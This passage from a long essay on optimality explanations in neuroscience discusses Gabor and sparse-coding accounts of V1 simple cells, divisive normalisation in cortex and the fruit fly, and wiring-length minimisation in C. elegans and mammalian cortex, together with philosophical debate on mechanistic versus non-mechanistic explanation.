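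Hubel and Wiesel called some of these cells *simple*, because a map made with small spots of light is enough to predict their responses. The map has *on* regions, where light makes the cell fire more, and *off* regions, where light makes it fire less. A cell is simple by the criteria in *A computational theory of visual receptive fields* if light adds up within each region, on and off regions counteract each other, and the map predicts the cell's responses to both still and moving spots.

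A cell's field might have an on strip in the middle and an off strip on either side, with weights of −1, 2 and −1. The cell's predicted response is the sum of the light in each strip multiplied by that strip's weight. Even light of 5 units gives −5 + 10 − 5 = 0. A bright bar on the middle strip, with light of 3, 5 and 3, gives 4. If the bar moves one strip to the left, the sum is −2, and the cell stays silent because it cannot fire at a negative rate. A bar at right angles to the strips brightens all three equally, so its effects cancel. The cell is therefore selective for the position and angle of a bar.

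### The Gabor function

Real fields have soft borders, and a formula called the Gabor function describes them better than three strips do. With $x$ measured across the strips and $y$ along them, it gives the weight at each point as

$$g(x,y) = K \exp\!\left[-\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x^2}{a^2} + \frac{y^2}{b^2}\right)\right]\cos(2\pi f x + P).$$

The cosine produces alternating stripes, on where it is positive and off where it is negative. The *spatial frequency* $f$ is the number of on–off cycles per degree of the visual field. The phase $P$ shifts the stripes sideways. At $P = 0$ an on stripe lies in the centre and the cell responds best to a line, while at $P = 90°$ the border between an on and an off stripe lies there and the cell responds best to an edge. The exponential is a bell-shaped envelope that fades the stripes out away from the centre. Its width across the stripes depends on $a$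 and its length along them on $b$, while $K$ sets the overall strength. Rotating the axes gives a cell that responds best to another angle. The number of stripes that remain visible depends on $a \times f$, and when this product is small, little remains except a blob.

Jones and Palmer (1987) tested the function on simple cells in cats, using two independent sets of measurements. They mapped each cell's field with small spots and recorded its responses to drifting gratings, which are patterns of parallel light and dark bars. In *The two-dimensional spectral structure of simple receptive fields in cat striate cortex*, Jones, Stepnoski and Palmer (1987) describe the grating method, which they applied to 36 cells with spatial frequencies and angles drawn in random order from a 16 × 16 array. Jones and Palmer found the Gabor function closest to each spot map, and the remaining errors looked like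 random noise. They then fitted the grating responses separately and got similar values for most of the parameters. If a cell simply adds up weighted light, its spot map should predict its response to gratings, so the agreement is a good test of both that assumption and the formula.

In their abstract, Jones and Palmer call the Gabor function "a useful and reasonably accurate description" of most spatial aspects of the receptive fields. They then infer that "an optimal strategy has evolved" for sampling images. The fit supports the description, but the claim about evolution needs an argument that the function is the best solution to some problem the visual system has.

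### Position against frequency

The physicist Dennis Gabor supplied the basis for such an argument in 1946, in a theory of communication signals. To distinguish a pattern that repeats three times per degree from one that repeats four times, a filter must cover enough of the pattern for the difference to build up. But the more of the image a filter covers, the less its response reveals about where the pattern is. In one dimension, the limit is

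$$\Delta x\,\Delta f \;\geq\; \frac{1}{4\pi} \approx 0.08.$$

Here $\Delta x$ is the filter's spread in space, measured as the standard deviation of position weighted by the filter's squared values. $\Delta f$ is the same measure for the filter's Fourier transform, which gives the amount of each spatial frequency in the filter. This inequality also underlies Heisenberg's uncertainty principle in physics.

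A filter centred on 3 cycles per degree with a spatial spread of 0.1 degrees has a frequency spread of at least 0.8 cycles per degree, so it responds well to frequencies from about 2.2 to 3.8. Halving the spatial spread to 0.05 degrees doubles the minimum frequency spread to 1.6 and widens the range to about 1.4 to 4.6. The filter's response then indicates position more precisely, but it barely distinguishes coarse patterns from fine ones.

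A bell-shaped envelope of width $a$ minimises the product of spatial spread and frequency spread. The spatial spread is $a/\sqrt{2}$ and the frequency spread is $1/(2\sqrt{2}\,\pi a)$, so their product is $1/4\pi$ for any $a$. In 1985 John Daugman extended the result to two dimensions, where a filter can also be selective for angle. He proposed that the receptive fields of simple cells have their shape because it gives the most precise joint information about position, angle and spatial frequency. In this optimality explanation, the objective is the smallest joint uncertainty and the strategy set is all linear filters.

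There is a flaw in applying this to single cells. The function that reaches the bound is complex-valued, because it multiplies the envelope by

$$e^{2\pi i f x} = \cos(2\pi f x) + i\sin(2\pi f x).$$

A cell's map contains only real numbers, so it can match the cosine half or the sine half but not both. Each half is a sum of two complex waves, one at frequency $f$ and one at $-f$. Measured over both, the example filter's frequency spread is about 3.1 instead of 0.8, and the product is about four times the minimum. The only real-valued functions that reach the bound exactly are bell curves without stripes, so the objective, taken literally, predicts cells with no off regions.

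David Stork and Hugh Wilson made this objection in 1990. *Invariance of visual operations at the level of receptive fields* summarises their argument that the real-valued functions that minimise the uncertainty are derivatives of a Gaussian, the bell curve. The first derivative has one on and one off region, like an edge detector, and the second has a central strip with a strip of the opposite sign on each side. Stork and Wilson added that these functions often fit measured cells better than Gabor functions do. They also pointed out that which function minimises the uncertainty depends on how one measures spread, and the standard deviation is only one option.

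Defenders of the Gabor account have two replies. The first is to count only the positive frequencies, because the negative frequencies of a real-valued filter mirror them and add no information. The product then falls back almost to the minimum. The second is that two cells whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart could together supply the cosine and sine halves. In 1981 Daniel Pollen and Steven Ronner found neighbouring cells in cats related in this way. However, this reply makes the pair optimal, rather than the single cell whose shape needed explaining.

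Even if one of these replies works, the bound does not explain why simple cells usually have only a few stripes, since a blob and a filter with twenty stripes can both reach it. *How Uncertainty Bounds the Shape Index of Simple Cells* tries to narrow the range of shapes by applying the uncertainty principle again. The bound also holds for every possible image, including random noise, so it cannot connect the cells to the world that animals see. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties*, argued that a code can sensibly be called efficient only in relation to the images it is likely to receive. He compared codes by how they represent photographs of trees, rocks and bushes.

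### Learning a sparse code

Nine years later, Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, set out to derive the cells' shapes from photographs. They assumed that any small patch of an image, $I(x,y)$, is approximately a sum of basic patterns $\phi_i(x,y)$, each multiplied by an activity $a_i$. The patterns stay the same from one patch to the next, while the activities change. Olshausen and Field looked for patterns that make it possible to reproduce natural images accurately with only a few activities far from zero. Their objective is to minimise

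$$E = \sum_{x,y}\Big[I(x,y) - \sum_i a_i\,\phi_i(x,y)\Big]^2 + \lambda\sum_i S\!\left(\frac{a_i}{\sigma}\right).$$

The first term is the squared error between the patch and its reconstruction. The second penalises activity, where $\sigma$ sets the scale and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty relative to accuracy. Olshausen and Field tried three forms of $S$, including $|x|$ and $\log(1+x^2)$, and got similar results with each.

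These forms all penalise activity less when it is concentrated in a few units. Suppose two units have activities of 1 and 1, or of 1.41 and 0. The sum of squares is 2 in both cases. With $S = |x|$, the penalty is 2 for the shared activity and 1.41 for the concentrated activity. With $S = \log(1+x^2)$, the penalties are 1.39 and 1.10.

The training used 16 × 16 pixel patches from ten photographs of natural surroundings in the American northwest. Olshausen and Field first filtered the photographs so that coarse patterns, which dominate natural images, would not also dominate the error term.

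1. They began with 192 random patterns, which look like television static.
2. For each patch, they held the patterns fixed and adjusted the activities until $E$ stopped falling appreciably.
3. They subtracted the reconstruction from the patch, which left the part of the image that the patterns had failed to capture.
4. After every 100 patches, they moved each pattern slightly towards the leftover parts of the patches, in proportion to how active its unit had been. They also rescaled the patterns to keep the activities equally variable.
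5. They repeated this about 4,000 times, until the patterns stopped changing.

Almost all the resulting patterns were small striped patches, which together covered the whole range of positions, angles and scales. Each pattern is what a unit contributes to the reconstruction, which may differ from what makes the unit respond. Olshausen and Field therefore mapped the units' receptive fields with single spots, much as a physiologist would, and found them very similar to the patterns.

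Nobody had put stripes or a Gabor function into the procedure, so they must have come from the photographs, the objective or some bias in the method. When Olshausen and Field trained the system on artificial images made of a few scattered pixels, it learned single pixels, and when they made the images from a few gratings, it learned gratings. The method therefore has no strong bias towards small striped patches. They also applied principal components analysis, which finds patterns at right angles to one another that account for as much of the variation as possible. On natural images it produced patterns that extended over the whole patch, and it produced the same patterns when the images had the same mix of spatial frequencies but randomised phases, which destroys edges. Principal components analysis uses only correlations between pairs of pixels, whereas an edge is a relation among many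 pixels. The penalty on activity makes their system sensitive to such relations.

One could read this penalty as a limit on energy, as in Attwell and Laughlin's calculation. Olshausen and Field used it because they wanted activities to be as statistically independent as possible, since an independent code separates out the structure of an image for later stages of vision. They also mention that the penalty can represent an assumption about the probability of each level of activity. The equation is the same under all three interpretations, so we can't tell from its success which one is right about the brain.

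### Stripes and blobs

The match with real cells was good but not exact. The learned fields responded to a range of frequencies about 1.1 octaves wide on average (an octave is a doubling of frequency), compared with about 1.5 in simple cells. They were 1.3 times as long as they were wide, compared with about 2 in the cells. Olshausen and Field called these figures reasonably similar. Their model did not explain why some simple cells respond only to movement in one direction.

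In 2002 Dario Ringach found a larger discrepancy when he measured simple cells in macaque monkeys. Gabor functions again described the fields well. But sparse coding and independent component analysis, a related method that makes the outputs as independent as possible, both predicted more stripes than the cells had. Neither method produced the blob-like fields that Ringach found in many cells, which were only weakly selective for angle and responded to coarse patterns.

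Later models fixed much of this by changing the penalty. In 2007 Martin Rehn and Friedrich Sommer limited the number of active units instead of their summed activity, and obtained both blobs and striped fields, in a mixture close to Ringach's. It was also unclear how the brain could learn such a code. The leftover part of an image depends on all the active units, so adjusting each synapse seemed to require information about the receptive fields of many distant cells. Olshausen and Field had suggested that a network could do this with local connections, but critics doubted that cortex could. In 2011 researchers at Berkeley built a network of spiking cells in which each synapse changes according to the activity of the two cells it connects. The network also learned the range of shapes that Ringach had measured.

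These models came after the measurements they match, so their fit is weaker evidence than Laughlin's fit was for the fly. A modeller can choose the form of the penalty, its weight and the number of units. *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997) examines codes with more patterns than the image has dimensions. In such a code, many sets of activities can reproduce the same patch, and the penalty determines which set the model uses. In 2023 Ioannis Rentzeperis and colleagues compared penalties on summed activity with penalties closer to a count of active units. Models with the second kind of penalty reconstructed images more accurately at the same level of sparseness, but both kinds produced fields like those in V1. The shapes of the fields alone are therefore weak evidence about which penalty the brain uses, if it uses either.

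### Description or explanation

None of this evidence concerns the circuit that gives a simple cell its receptive field. Kaplan's (2011) *Explanation and description in computational neuroscience* would count that as a serious gap, because by its 3M standard a model that leaves out the mechanism only describes or predicts, rather than explains. One of its examples is an equation that models retinal cells by subtracting a wide bell curve from a narrow one. The equation fits the cells' round receptive fields, each with a centre and an opposing surround, but doesn't describe how retinal circuits produce them.

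Chirimuuta (2013), in *Minimal models and canonical neural computations*, assumes that Kaplan would judge the Gabor model in the same way. She accepts that none of its parameters refers to a part of a neuron or a circuit. A mechanistic explanation might instead start from Hubel and Wiesel's proposal that each simple cell receives input from cells whose round receptive fields lie along a line. These input cells are in the thalamus, which relays signals from the eye to the cortex. We could then ask what happens if we silence half of them, whereas the spatial frequency $f$ in the Gabor function doesn't correspond to anything we could silence.

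Chirimuuta replies that neuroscientists also ask why cells have the properties they do, and that the Gabor model helps to answer this. She explains why simple cells have elongated fields of the kind the function fits by citing Daugman's proposal that such fields minimise joint uncertainty and so code visual information efficiently. The explanation supports an answer to a what-if question: if V1 did not need information about spatial frequency, its fields would minimise uncertainty about position alone. She argues that comparing V1 with an optimal system is explanatory, without assuming that V1 is optimal, as long as some process in evolution, development or recent experience tends to improve neural codes. In her view, the explanation does not have to identify that process.

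Kaplan and Chirimuuta are partly discussing different uses of the equation. Jones and Palmer adjusted its parameters to match each cell, so their use of it only describes the fields. In Daugman's argument, the same equation is the solution to a problem about uncertainty that he could state without looking at any cell. If this argument explains the fields, it does so mainly through the objective and the bound, and the fitted equation specifies what needs explaining. Chirimuuta is therefore right that a model with no variables for parts of the brain can be part of an explanation. But this explanation is correct only if the fields have their shape because it reduces joint uncertainty.

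### When several objectives fit

*Normative theory of visual receptive fields* (Lindeberg, 2021) offers an answer to Chirimuuta's why-question that differs from sparse coding, deriving receptive fields from symmetry requirements. The filters' responses must change in a corresponding way when an object moves across the image, changes size with distance or turns at a slant to the viewer. Smoothing an image to a coarser scale must also never strengthen its bright and dark peaks. Together with a few other conditions, such as linearity, these requirements lead to filters built from Gaussian derivatives, which agree well with recorded cells. The constraints narrow the strategy set to one family of filters, leaving little to decide by ranking.

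The three accounts predict slightly different shapes. Gabor functions have ripples of constant width under their envelope, unlike Gaussian derivatives. Cao and Yamins (2021) point out in *Explanatory models in neuroscience* that the patterns from sparse coding are not exactly Gabor functions either. These differences are hard to use to test the accounts, because cells vary a good deal and recordings are noisy. When physiologists in the 1980s measured cells' tuning to angle and frequency together, they found that Gabor functions and Gaussian derivatives both fitted the data better than the shape expected from a row of thalamic cells, but they could not choose between the two. Cao and Yamins add that deep networks trained to recognise objects predict V1 responses better than either the Gabor model or sparse coding.

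The accounts may converge for a reason. Edges in natural images are local, and each has its own angle, so a filter that is compact in both position and frequency will respond strongly to a few edges and weakly to everything else. Such a filter gives a sparse code whether or not anything selected it for sparseness. Conversely, a system that learns a sparse code will end up with filters of fairly low uncertainty. Both objectives could therefore describe the same cells correctly while only one explains why the cells are like that. If evolution and learning favoured sparse activity, low uncertainty is a by-product and does not explain the cells' filters, even though they come close to minimising it.

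This weakens Chirimuuta's reply. She can still say that one of these accounts may explain the fields without describing a mechanism. But the match between the Gabor function and the cells does not show that Daugman's account is the right one, since its rivals match the cells too. Nor can anyone giving such an explanation leave the optimising process entirely to other researchers, because evidence about that process is one of the few kinds that could distinguish between the objectives. Evidence about circuits could also help, because sparse coding needs units to compete, so that one unit's activity reduces the need for another's, whereas a bank of independent Gabor filters needs no competition. Wajnerman Paz (2017), in *Pluralistic Mechanism*, argues that every explanation of this kind is at least partly mechanistic. Even someone who rejects that general claim has a practical reason to want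 the mechanism for simple cells, since it could help decide between the rival accounts.

Chirimuuta's later work suggests a way to avoid choosing. According to BJPS Review of Books' *Mazviita Chirimuuta, The Brain Abstracted*, her book, which includes simple cells among its historical examples, traces many disputes to treating different simplifying frameworks as rival accounts of what the brain is truly like. That diagnosis fits the choice between Gabor functions and Gaussian derivatives, since convenience is a good reason to prefer one description over the other. It fits the objectives less well, because they imply different answers to what-if questions. If an animal's ancestors had lived among images with no edges, the uncertainty bound would be the same, so the best filters would not change on Daugman's account. They would change on Olshausen and Field's account, just as their system learned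 single pixels when trained on images built from single pixels.

In 2013 Chirimuuta classed efficient coding explanations as causal, partly because experiments and simulations indicate that the visual system adjusts its code when the statistics of images change. That evidence concerns how cells reduce the overlap between their signals, so it supports objectives that depend on images, unlike Daugman's. By 2018 she was treating the Gabor model as a candidate for non-causal explanation, which fits Daugman's objective because no change in surroundings could alter the bound it relies on.

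In 1970 Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper reported that kittens raised among stripes of a single orientation had almost no V1 cells that preferred the orientation at right angles to it. Frank Sengpiel and colleagues found a weaker effect in 1999. The orientation the kittens had seen took up as much as twice the area of cortex, but cells for the other orientations were still there. Kittens with no visual experience also have some orientation-selective cells, so experience cannot be the only source of them. These results support an objective that depends on images, at least for the share of cells that prefer each angle. They are much weaker evidence about the shape of each cell's field. Independent component analysis, or a simple rule that strengthens whichever connections are most active, would also predict a shift towards the angles an animal has seen.

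## Divisive normalisation across brain areas and species

A weighted sum predicts a simple cell's response to one bar but not to two bars at once. In the three-strip example, adding a bar at right angles to a well-placed one should change nothing, but in real cells it markedly reduces the response, an effect called cross-orientation suppression. Real cells' responses also level off as contrast rises, whereas a weighted sum would keep growing.

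In 1992 David Heeger proposed that the cortex divides each cell's response by the pooled activity of its neighbours, a computation now called *divisive normalisation*. Neuroscientists have since fitted much the same equation to the retina, the auditory cortex and the fruit fly's sense of smell, where quite different mechanisms seem to carry it out. If the mechanisms do differ, it is unclear whether any of them can explain why the computation is so common.

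### Dividing by the neighbours

In its usual form, the equation is

$$R_j = \gamma\,\frac{D_j^{\,n}}{\sigma^n + \sum_k D_k^{\,n}}.$$

$R_j$ is the response of cell $j$, and $D_j$ is its drive, which for a simple cell is the weighted sum of light. The sum in the denominator runs over a pool of cells that usually includes cell $j$ itself. The constant $\gamma$ sets the highest possible response, and $\sigma$ sets how strong the drive must be before the response levels off. The exponent $n$, about 2 on average in V1, exaggerates the difference between strong and weak drives.

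Suppose a pool has two cells, one driven only by vertical bars and the other only by horizontal bars. Each cell's drive equals the contrast of its bar in per cent, with $\gamma = 100$ impulses per second, $\sigma = 10$ and $n = 2$. The vertical cell then responds as follows, in impulses per second.

| Contrast of vertical bar | Vertical bar alone | With a horizontal bar of contrast 20 |
|---|---|---|
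| 10 | 50 | 17 |
| 20 | 80 | 44 |
| 40 | 94 | 76 |
| 80 | 98 | 93 |

When the vertical bar appears alone, the response saturates as contrast rises. Doubling the contrast from 10 to 20 adds 30 impulses per second, but doubling it from 40 to 80 adds only about 4. Adding the horizontal bar leaves the vertical cell's drive unchanged but adds 400 to the denominator. This cuts the response by two thirds when the vertical bar is faint and by 6 per cent when it is strong.

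A cell that saturated without any influence from its neighbours, because it could not fire any faster, would lose its selectivity. Suppose a stimulus drives one cell twice as strongly as another, with drives of 20 and 10 at low contrast and 80 and 40 at high contrast. If each cell divided only by its own drive, the responses would be 80 and 50 at low contrast, but 98 and 94 at high contrast, which are almost the same. With a shared pool, the responses are 67 and 17 at low contrast and 79 and 20 at high contrast. The ratio stays at four to one because both cells have the same denominator. Chirimuuta recounts Heeger's suggestion that normalisation keeps simple cells selective for angle at any contrast.

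Heeger's evidence came largely from existing recordings of cat cells. According to Columbia University's *Normalization*, he and John Robson had pointed out that one process could produce both the levelling-off and the inhibition between cortical cells. When the angle of a pattern suits a cell poorly, the cell still levels off as contrast rises, although it is firing far below its maximum rate. This is strong evidence against a simple ceiling on firing. The equation predicts the levelling-off because contrast raises the denominator whatever the angle.

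### Smell in the fruit fly

In the cortex, changing a cell's drive without also changing its neighbours' activity is hard. Olsen, Bhandawat and Wilson (2010), in *Divisive Normalization in Olfactory Population Codes*, avoided this problem by using the fly's olfactory system. All the receptor neurons of one type connect to a single cluster of synapses, called a glomerulus, where they excite projection neurons that carry the signal further into the brain. Each projection neuron gets its direct input from one glomerulus, but activity in the others can inhibit it.

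Olsen and colleagues used "private" odours, each of which excites only one type of receptor neuron, and a "public" odour, pentyl acetate, which excites many types but not the ones under study. For one glomerulus they tested 20 combinations of the public odour and a private one at different concentrations. More pentyl acetate meant a weaker response to the private odour. The equation that best fitted the projection neuron's firing rate was

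$$\text{PN} = R_{\max}\,\frac{\text{ORN}^{1.5}}{\text{ORN}^{1.5} + \sigma^{1.5} + s^{1.5}},$$

where ORN is the firing rate of the receptor neurons that excite it directly and $s$ is the suppression from the rest. The value of $s$ rose in proportion to the total activity of the receptor neurons, which the researchers estimated from the voltage in the antenna. An equation in which the neighbours cut every response by the same fraction fitted less well. Pentyl acetate suppressed responses to faint private odours most, just as the horizontal bar in the table has most effect when the vertical bar is faint.

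The researchers then used only the activity of the direct inputs and the total activity to predict responses to odours they had not used to build the model. The predictions accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in one glomerulus and 87 per cent in another. This is better evidence than a good fit to the original recordings, because the researchers had fixed the constants before making the predictions.

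### One equation, several mechanisms

Drugs that block GABA, the main inhibitory neurotransmitter, removed the suppression in the fly. In V1, blocking GABA does not abolish cross-orientation suppression. Chirimuuta describes this result as damning for the first detailed mechanism that Heeger and Matteo Carandini proposed, in 1994.

That mechanism was *shunting inhibition*, in which neighbouring cells open channels in a cell's membrane and let current leak out. By Ohm's law, the voltage that an input current $I$ produces is

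$$V = \frac{I}{g_0 + g_{\text{pool}}},$$

where $g_0$ is the membrane's resting conductance and $g_{\text{pool}}$ is the conductance that the neighbours add. If $g_{\text{pool}}$ grows with the neighbours' activity, the membrane performs the division.

In 2002 Carandini, Heeger and Walter Senn proposed *synaptic depression* instead. Synapses weaken with use because they run short of transmitter. Suppose each impulse releases a fraction $u$ of the available transmitter, and the synapse recovers over a time $\tau$. At a steady firing rate $r$, loss and recovery balance when a fraction $1/(1 + u\tau r)$ remains, so the signal that gets through is proportional to

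$$\frac{r}{1 + u\tau r}.$$

Synaptic depression, the weakening of synapses with use, can also act as division. The thalamic cells that supply V1 respond to bars at any angle, so a horizontal bar can weaken the synapses that carry the signal from a vertical one. According to the xcorr blog post *Normalization as a canonical neural computation* (2012), depression may explain some aspects of normalisation but not all.

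Several other mechanisms are possible. Lecture slides from NYU list one in which the inputs to V1 saturate and the cell's firing threshold exaggerates the effect. This mechanism requires no inhibition between neighbouring cells. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* cites evidence for recurrent amplification, in which cortical cells excite one another and boost weak inputs more than strong ones.

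In 2012 Carandini and Heeger called normalisation a *canonical neural computation*, one of a small set of operations that the brain applies in many contexts. Their examples included several visual areas, hearing, the combination of senses, and attention. By then they had stopped looking for a single mechanism, and they thought the explanation for normalisation's prevalence "has to do with computation, not mechanism".

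### Removing shared contrast

Efficient coding offers a reason for divisive normalisation that applies whatever mechanism carries it out. In 2001 Odelia Schwartz and Eero Simoncelli studied how filters like those of simple cells respond to natural images, and how similar filters for sound respond to natural sounds. They found that neighbouring filters' responses depend on each other even when they are uncorrelated. A high-contrast image patch tends to produce large responses in both filters, positive or negative, while a smooth patch tends to produce small ones.

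Suppose two filters each give 1 or −1 in smooth image patches and 10 or −10 in high-contrast patches, with independent signs. The product of their responses averages zero, so they are uncorrelated. But if one filter gives 10, the other must give 10 or −10, so the two signals are partly redundant. If each response is divided by the size of the other, both filters give 1 or −1 in every patch, and neither response gives any information about the other. In real images the response sizes don't match exactly, and the real equation includes $\sigma$, so division removes much of the dependence but not all of it.

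Schwartz and Simoncelli chose the weight of each neighbour in the pool to suit the statistics of natural images or sounds. The resulting model reproduced nonlinear responses that physiologists had recorded in V1 and the auditory nerve. As with Laughlin's curve for the fly's eye, the environment and the objective determined much of what modellers would otherwise have fitted to neural data.

The argument applies only partly to smell. Olsen and colleagues simulated the responses of projection neurons using recordings from 24 types of receptor neuron exposed to 176 odour stimuli. Some odours excite most receptor types strongly and others weakly, so a single pattern, roughly the overall strength of the response, accounted for 49 per cent of the variation. Boosting weak signals separately in each glomerulus barely changed this figure, to 52 per cent. Adding division by the total activity made the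 glomeruli less correlated and helped a simple decoder tell odours apart.

However, Zwicker (2016) argues that dividing by the sum cannot reduce the correlations in odours themselves. In vision, cells that respond to similar things are often neighbours, so local inhibition can remove what they share. Molecules have no obvious arrangement by similarity that the brain could map. The two results are probably compatible, since division can remove correlations due to overall strength and still leave those due to certain molecules tending to occur together.

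### Minimal models

*Minimal Model Explanations* (Batterman and Rice, 2014) describes how to explain behaviour that very different systems share. On this account, a minimal model explains the behaviour because one can show that the details on which the systems differ are irrelevant to it, not because the model has features in common with real systems. Physicists call a group of systems that behave alike for this reason a universality class.

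The standard example comes from physics. When a liquid and its vapour are close to a critical temperature $T_c$, the difference between their densities shrinks roughly as $(T_c - T)^{0.33}$. The exponent is the same for many fluids, and the magnetisation of some magnets follows the same rule near their critical temperatures, although the forces are different. Physicists explain this by describing the systems at coarser and coarser scales and showing that the differences between the materials stop affecting the exponent. Even a crude model of particles on a grid can therefore give the right exponent.

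Ross (2015) argues that a model of neuronal excitability works in the same way and does not fit the mechanistic account. The model's mathematics shows why neurons with different ion channels start to fire in a similar way.

Chirimuuta saw a parallel with normalisation, because many neural systems follow one equation despite differences in their biophysics. She acknowledged that neuroscientists have no general derivation showing that these differences must be irrelevant. In her view, the explanation lies in what the computation is for. Different systems converge on normalisation because it meets their similar information-processing needs. She called models that support such explanations *I-minimal*, for "interpretative" and "informational".

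Chirimuuta argued against the idea that adding accurate detail generally makes a model more explanatory, which she saw as part of Kaplan's mapping requirement. A full account of GABA receptors in the fly and depressing synapses in the cat would hide what the two have in common. Some mechanists accept that leaving out detail can help. For example, the Hodgkin–Huxley equation can describe the changes in conductance that many kinds of neuron share without describing each one's channels. Chirimuuta thought normalisation was different because its mechanisms vary too much for even a very abstract description to cover them all.

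Her case is weaker than the one from physics because it lacks a derivation. A physicist can show that the details of a fluid do not affect the exponent. For normalisation, the evidence is that one equation fits many systems, together with a hypothesis about why they need it. Lange (2015) adds in *On "Minimal Model Explanations"* that an explanation that appeals to common features need not explain why they are common. Heeger's equation can explain why a horizontal bar suppresses a particular cell without explaining why so many brain areas normalise.

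### Several functions

Wajnerman Paz objected that the needs are as varied as the mechanisms. He drew six functions from Carandini and Heeger's review:

- using a cell's limited range of responses fully, as when the retina adapts to bright or dim light
- ignoring an irrelevant quantity, as when a fly recognises an odour at any concentration
- making it easier to read out a signal spread over many cells, such as the direction of motion
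- helping a simple classifier to tell stimuli apart
- averaging inputs that are similar but selecting the strongest when they differ
- reducing redundancy

*Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* adds others, including keeping a network stable when its cells excite one another.

Wajnerman Paz argued that if no single mechanism explains why normalisation is widespread, no single informational need does either. Efficiency can explain why one area normalises, but so can that area's mechanism. On his view, any feature of this kind that has an explanation therefore has a mechanistic explanation, even if it also has a non-mechanistic one.

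The variety of functions weakens the claim that normalisation is common because it is efficient, since "efficient" does not refer to a single objective. Selecting the strongest input discards information about the rest, whereas reducing redundancy is meant to make room for more information. Each area therefore needs its own evidence that normalisation is efficient there, such as the match in V1 between the normalisation pool's weights and natural images.

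Usefulness could still explain why normalisation is common, even if normalisation does not do the same job everywhere. Knives are common in kitchens because they are good for many jobs, and normalisation could be common for the same reason. A mechanist can similarly argue that normalisation is common because leaky membranes and synapses that run short of transmitter are ordinary features of neurons, and both produce division. Wajnerman Paz may therefore be right that neither side has an advantage, but wrong that neither can explain why normalisation is widespread.

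He also argued that the efficiency explanation contains a mechanistic one. To explain an area's behaviour by the best strategy, one must show that the area uses that strategy, and he considered the normalisation equation an abstract description of how it does so. The equation includes the pooled activity of neighbours, which makes a difference to cross-orientation suppression, and leaves out details that do not, such as the type of inhibition. This account works well for the fly, where $s$ tracks total receptor activity and GABA carries the suppression. It is less secure for V1, where saturated inputs and a firing threshold may cause the suppression. If they do, the sum over neighbouring cortical cells may not correspond to any part of the mechanism, even though the equation still fits.

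Some mechanists would go further and say that different mechanisms carry out different computations, so there is no widespread computation to explain. Recent work on V1 gives this view some support. *Distinct spatiotemporal mechanisms underlie extra-classical receptive field modulation in macaque V1 microcircuits* reports that normalisation differs between layers in spatial scale, tuning and timing. In *Learning divisive normalization in primary visual cortex*, a model trained on monkey cells' responses to natural images learned a normalisation pool that weights orientations unequally. Fang, Bloem and colleagues (2023) found in *Normalization by orientation-tuned surround in human V1-V3* that the classical version of normalisation, which pools over a range of orientations, could not account for the relative responses of human visual cortex to straight and curved lines.

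Defenders of divisive normalisation as a canonical computation can treat differences between brain areas and species as different settings of one equation. *Computational model links normalization to chemoarchitecture in the human visual system* notes that a canonical computation can meet a variety of needs with different parameters. But the equation's fit to many brain areas means less the more freely researchers can adjust the normalisation pool, the exponent and the weights.

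The usefulness and common-mechanism explanations make different predictions. If division is mainly a by-product of how neurons work, it should appear even where it serves no purpose, and its normalisation pool need not match the statistics of natural signals. Schwartz and Simoncelli's results support the usefulness explanation in V1 and the auditory nerve, because weights chosen to suit natural signals also reproduced the cells' responses.

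## The length of the brain's wiring

Researchers can measure how close the layout of a nervous system comes to the best possible design, but they have no such measure for normalisation in a brain area. Nerve fibres take up space, use energy and delay signals, so short wiring is a plausible objective. Anatomists can map the connections, and a computer can compare the real layout with alternatives. But these comparisons have led to opposite conclusions about the same worm's nervous system. It is therefore unclear how close to the optimum a layout must be before optimality explains it, and what else could explain a close match.

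### Four components in a row

The hypothesis of *component placement optimisation* takes the connections as given and holds that no other arrangement of the components would need less wire. If $c_{ij}$ is the number of connections between components $i$ and $j$, and $x_i$ is the position of component $i$ along a line, the objective is to minimise

$$L = \sum_{i<j} c_{ij}\,|x_i - x_j|.$$

Suppose four components, A to D, fill positions 1 to 4, with a sense organ fixed at position 0 and a muscle at position 5. The sense organ has one connection to A, and the muscle has one to D. C has one connection to A, one to B and two to D. The table gives the total wire length for three of the possible orders.

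| Order | Organ–A | A–C | B–C | C–D (two) | D–muscle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABCD | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| ACBD | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 8 |
| DBAC | 3 | 1 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |

The 24 possible orders have an average length of 11.7. ABCD is the shortest and DBAC the longest. Even in ABCD, A is two places away from C, so the best layout can include connections that could be shorter.

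An animal with the order ACBD would use 14 per cent more wire than it needs. On a scale from the best order (0) to the worst (1), it would score 0.11, and only one order would use less wire. ACBD looks nearly optimal on all three measures, but in larger systems a layout can do very well on one measure and badly on another.

### Ganglia and cortical areas

In 1994 Christopher Cherniak tested whether the layout of the nervous system minimises wiring length in *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a roundworm about a millimetre long with some 300 neurons. Most of the cell bodies sit in 11 clusters, called ganglia, along the body. Cherniak calculated the total wiring length for all 39,916,800 possible orders of the ganglia, and the real order was the shortest. He took the connections from anatomical data, so he could not adjust them to improve the result.

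The cortex has too many areas to search every possible layout, and nobody had measured the lengths of most of its connections. In *Global Optimization of Cerebral Cortex Layout*, Cherniak, Mokhtarzada and colleagues (2002) therefore scored layouts by counting the pairs of connected areas that do not touch. For 17 visual areas of macaque cortex, fewer than one in a million alternative layouts scored better than the real one. For 39 areas of cat cortex, three random samples of 100 billion layouts contained none that scored better.

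However, they also tried a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters the best layouts it has found so far, and it quickly found better layouts for the cat's cortex. Almost every random arrangement of 39 areas scatters connected areas across the cortex, so beating 100 billion of them shows that the real layout is far better than random but not that it is close to the best.

Part of an optimal system can look poorly arranged when its connections to the rest are ignored, so Cherniak and colleagues expected some alternative layouts of a part to be better than the real one. In the worm, two of the 24 possible orders of four neighbouring ganglia are better than the real order, but no order of all 11 is. The researchers predicted that the real layout's ranking would improve as they included more of the system, and it generally did in the worm, the macaque and the cat. This supports their explanation,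 but if they are right, a poor score on an incomplete map is only weak evidence against the hypothesis.

### Placing single neurons

In 2006 Beth Chen, David Hall and Dmitri Chklovskii predicted the positions of 279 individual neurons in the worm. They fixed the sense organs and muscles in their real places and let each neuron sit anywhere along the body. Without these fixed points, the cheapest layout would put every neuron in the same spot. They made the cost of a connection proportional to the square of its length, which allows an exact solution. Setting the derivative of the total cost to zero gives

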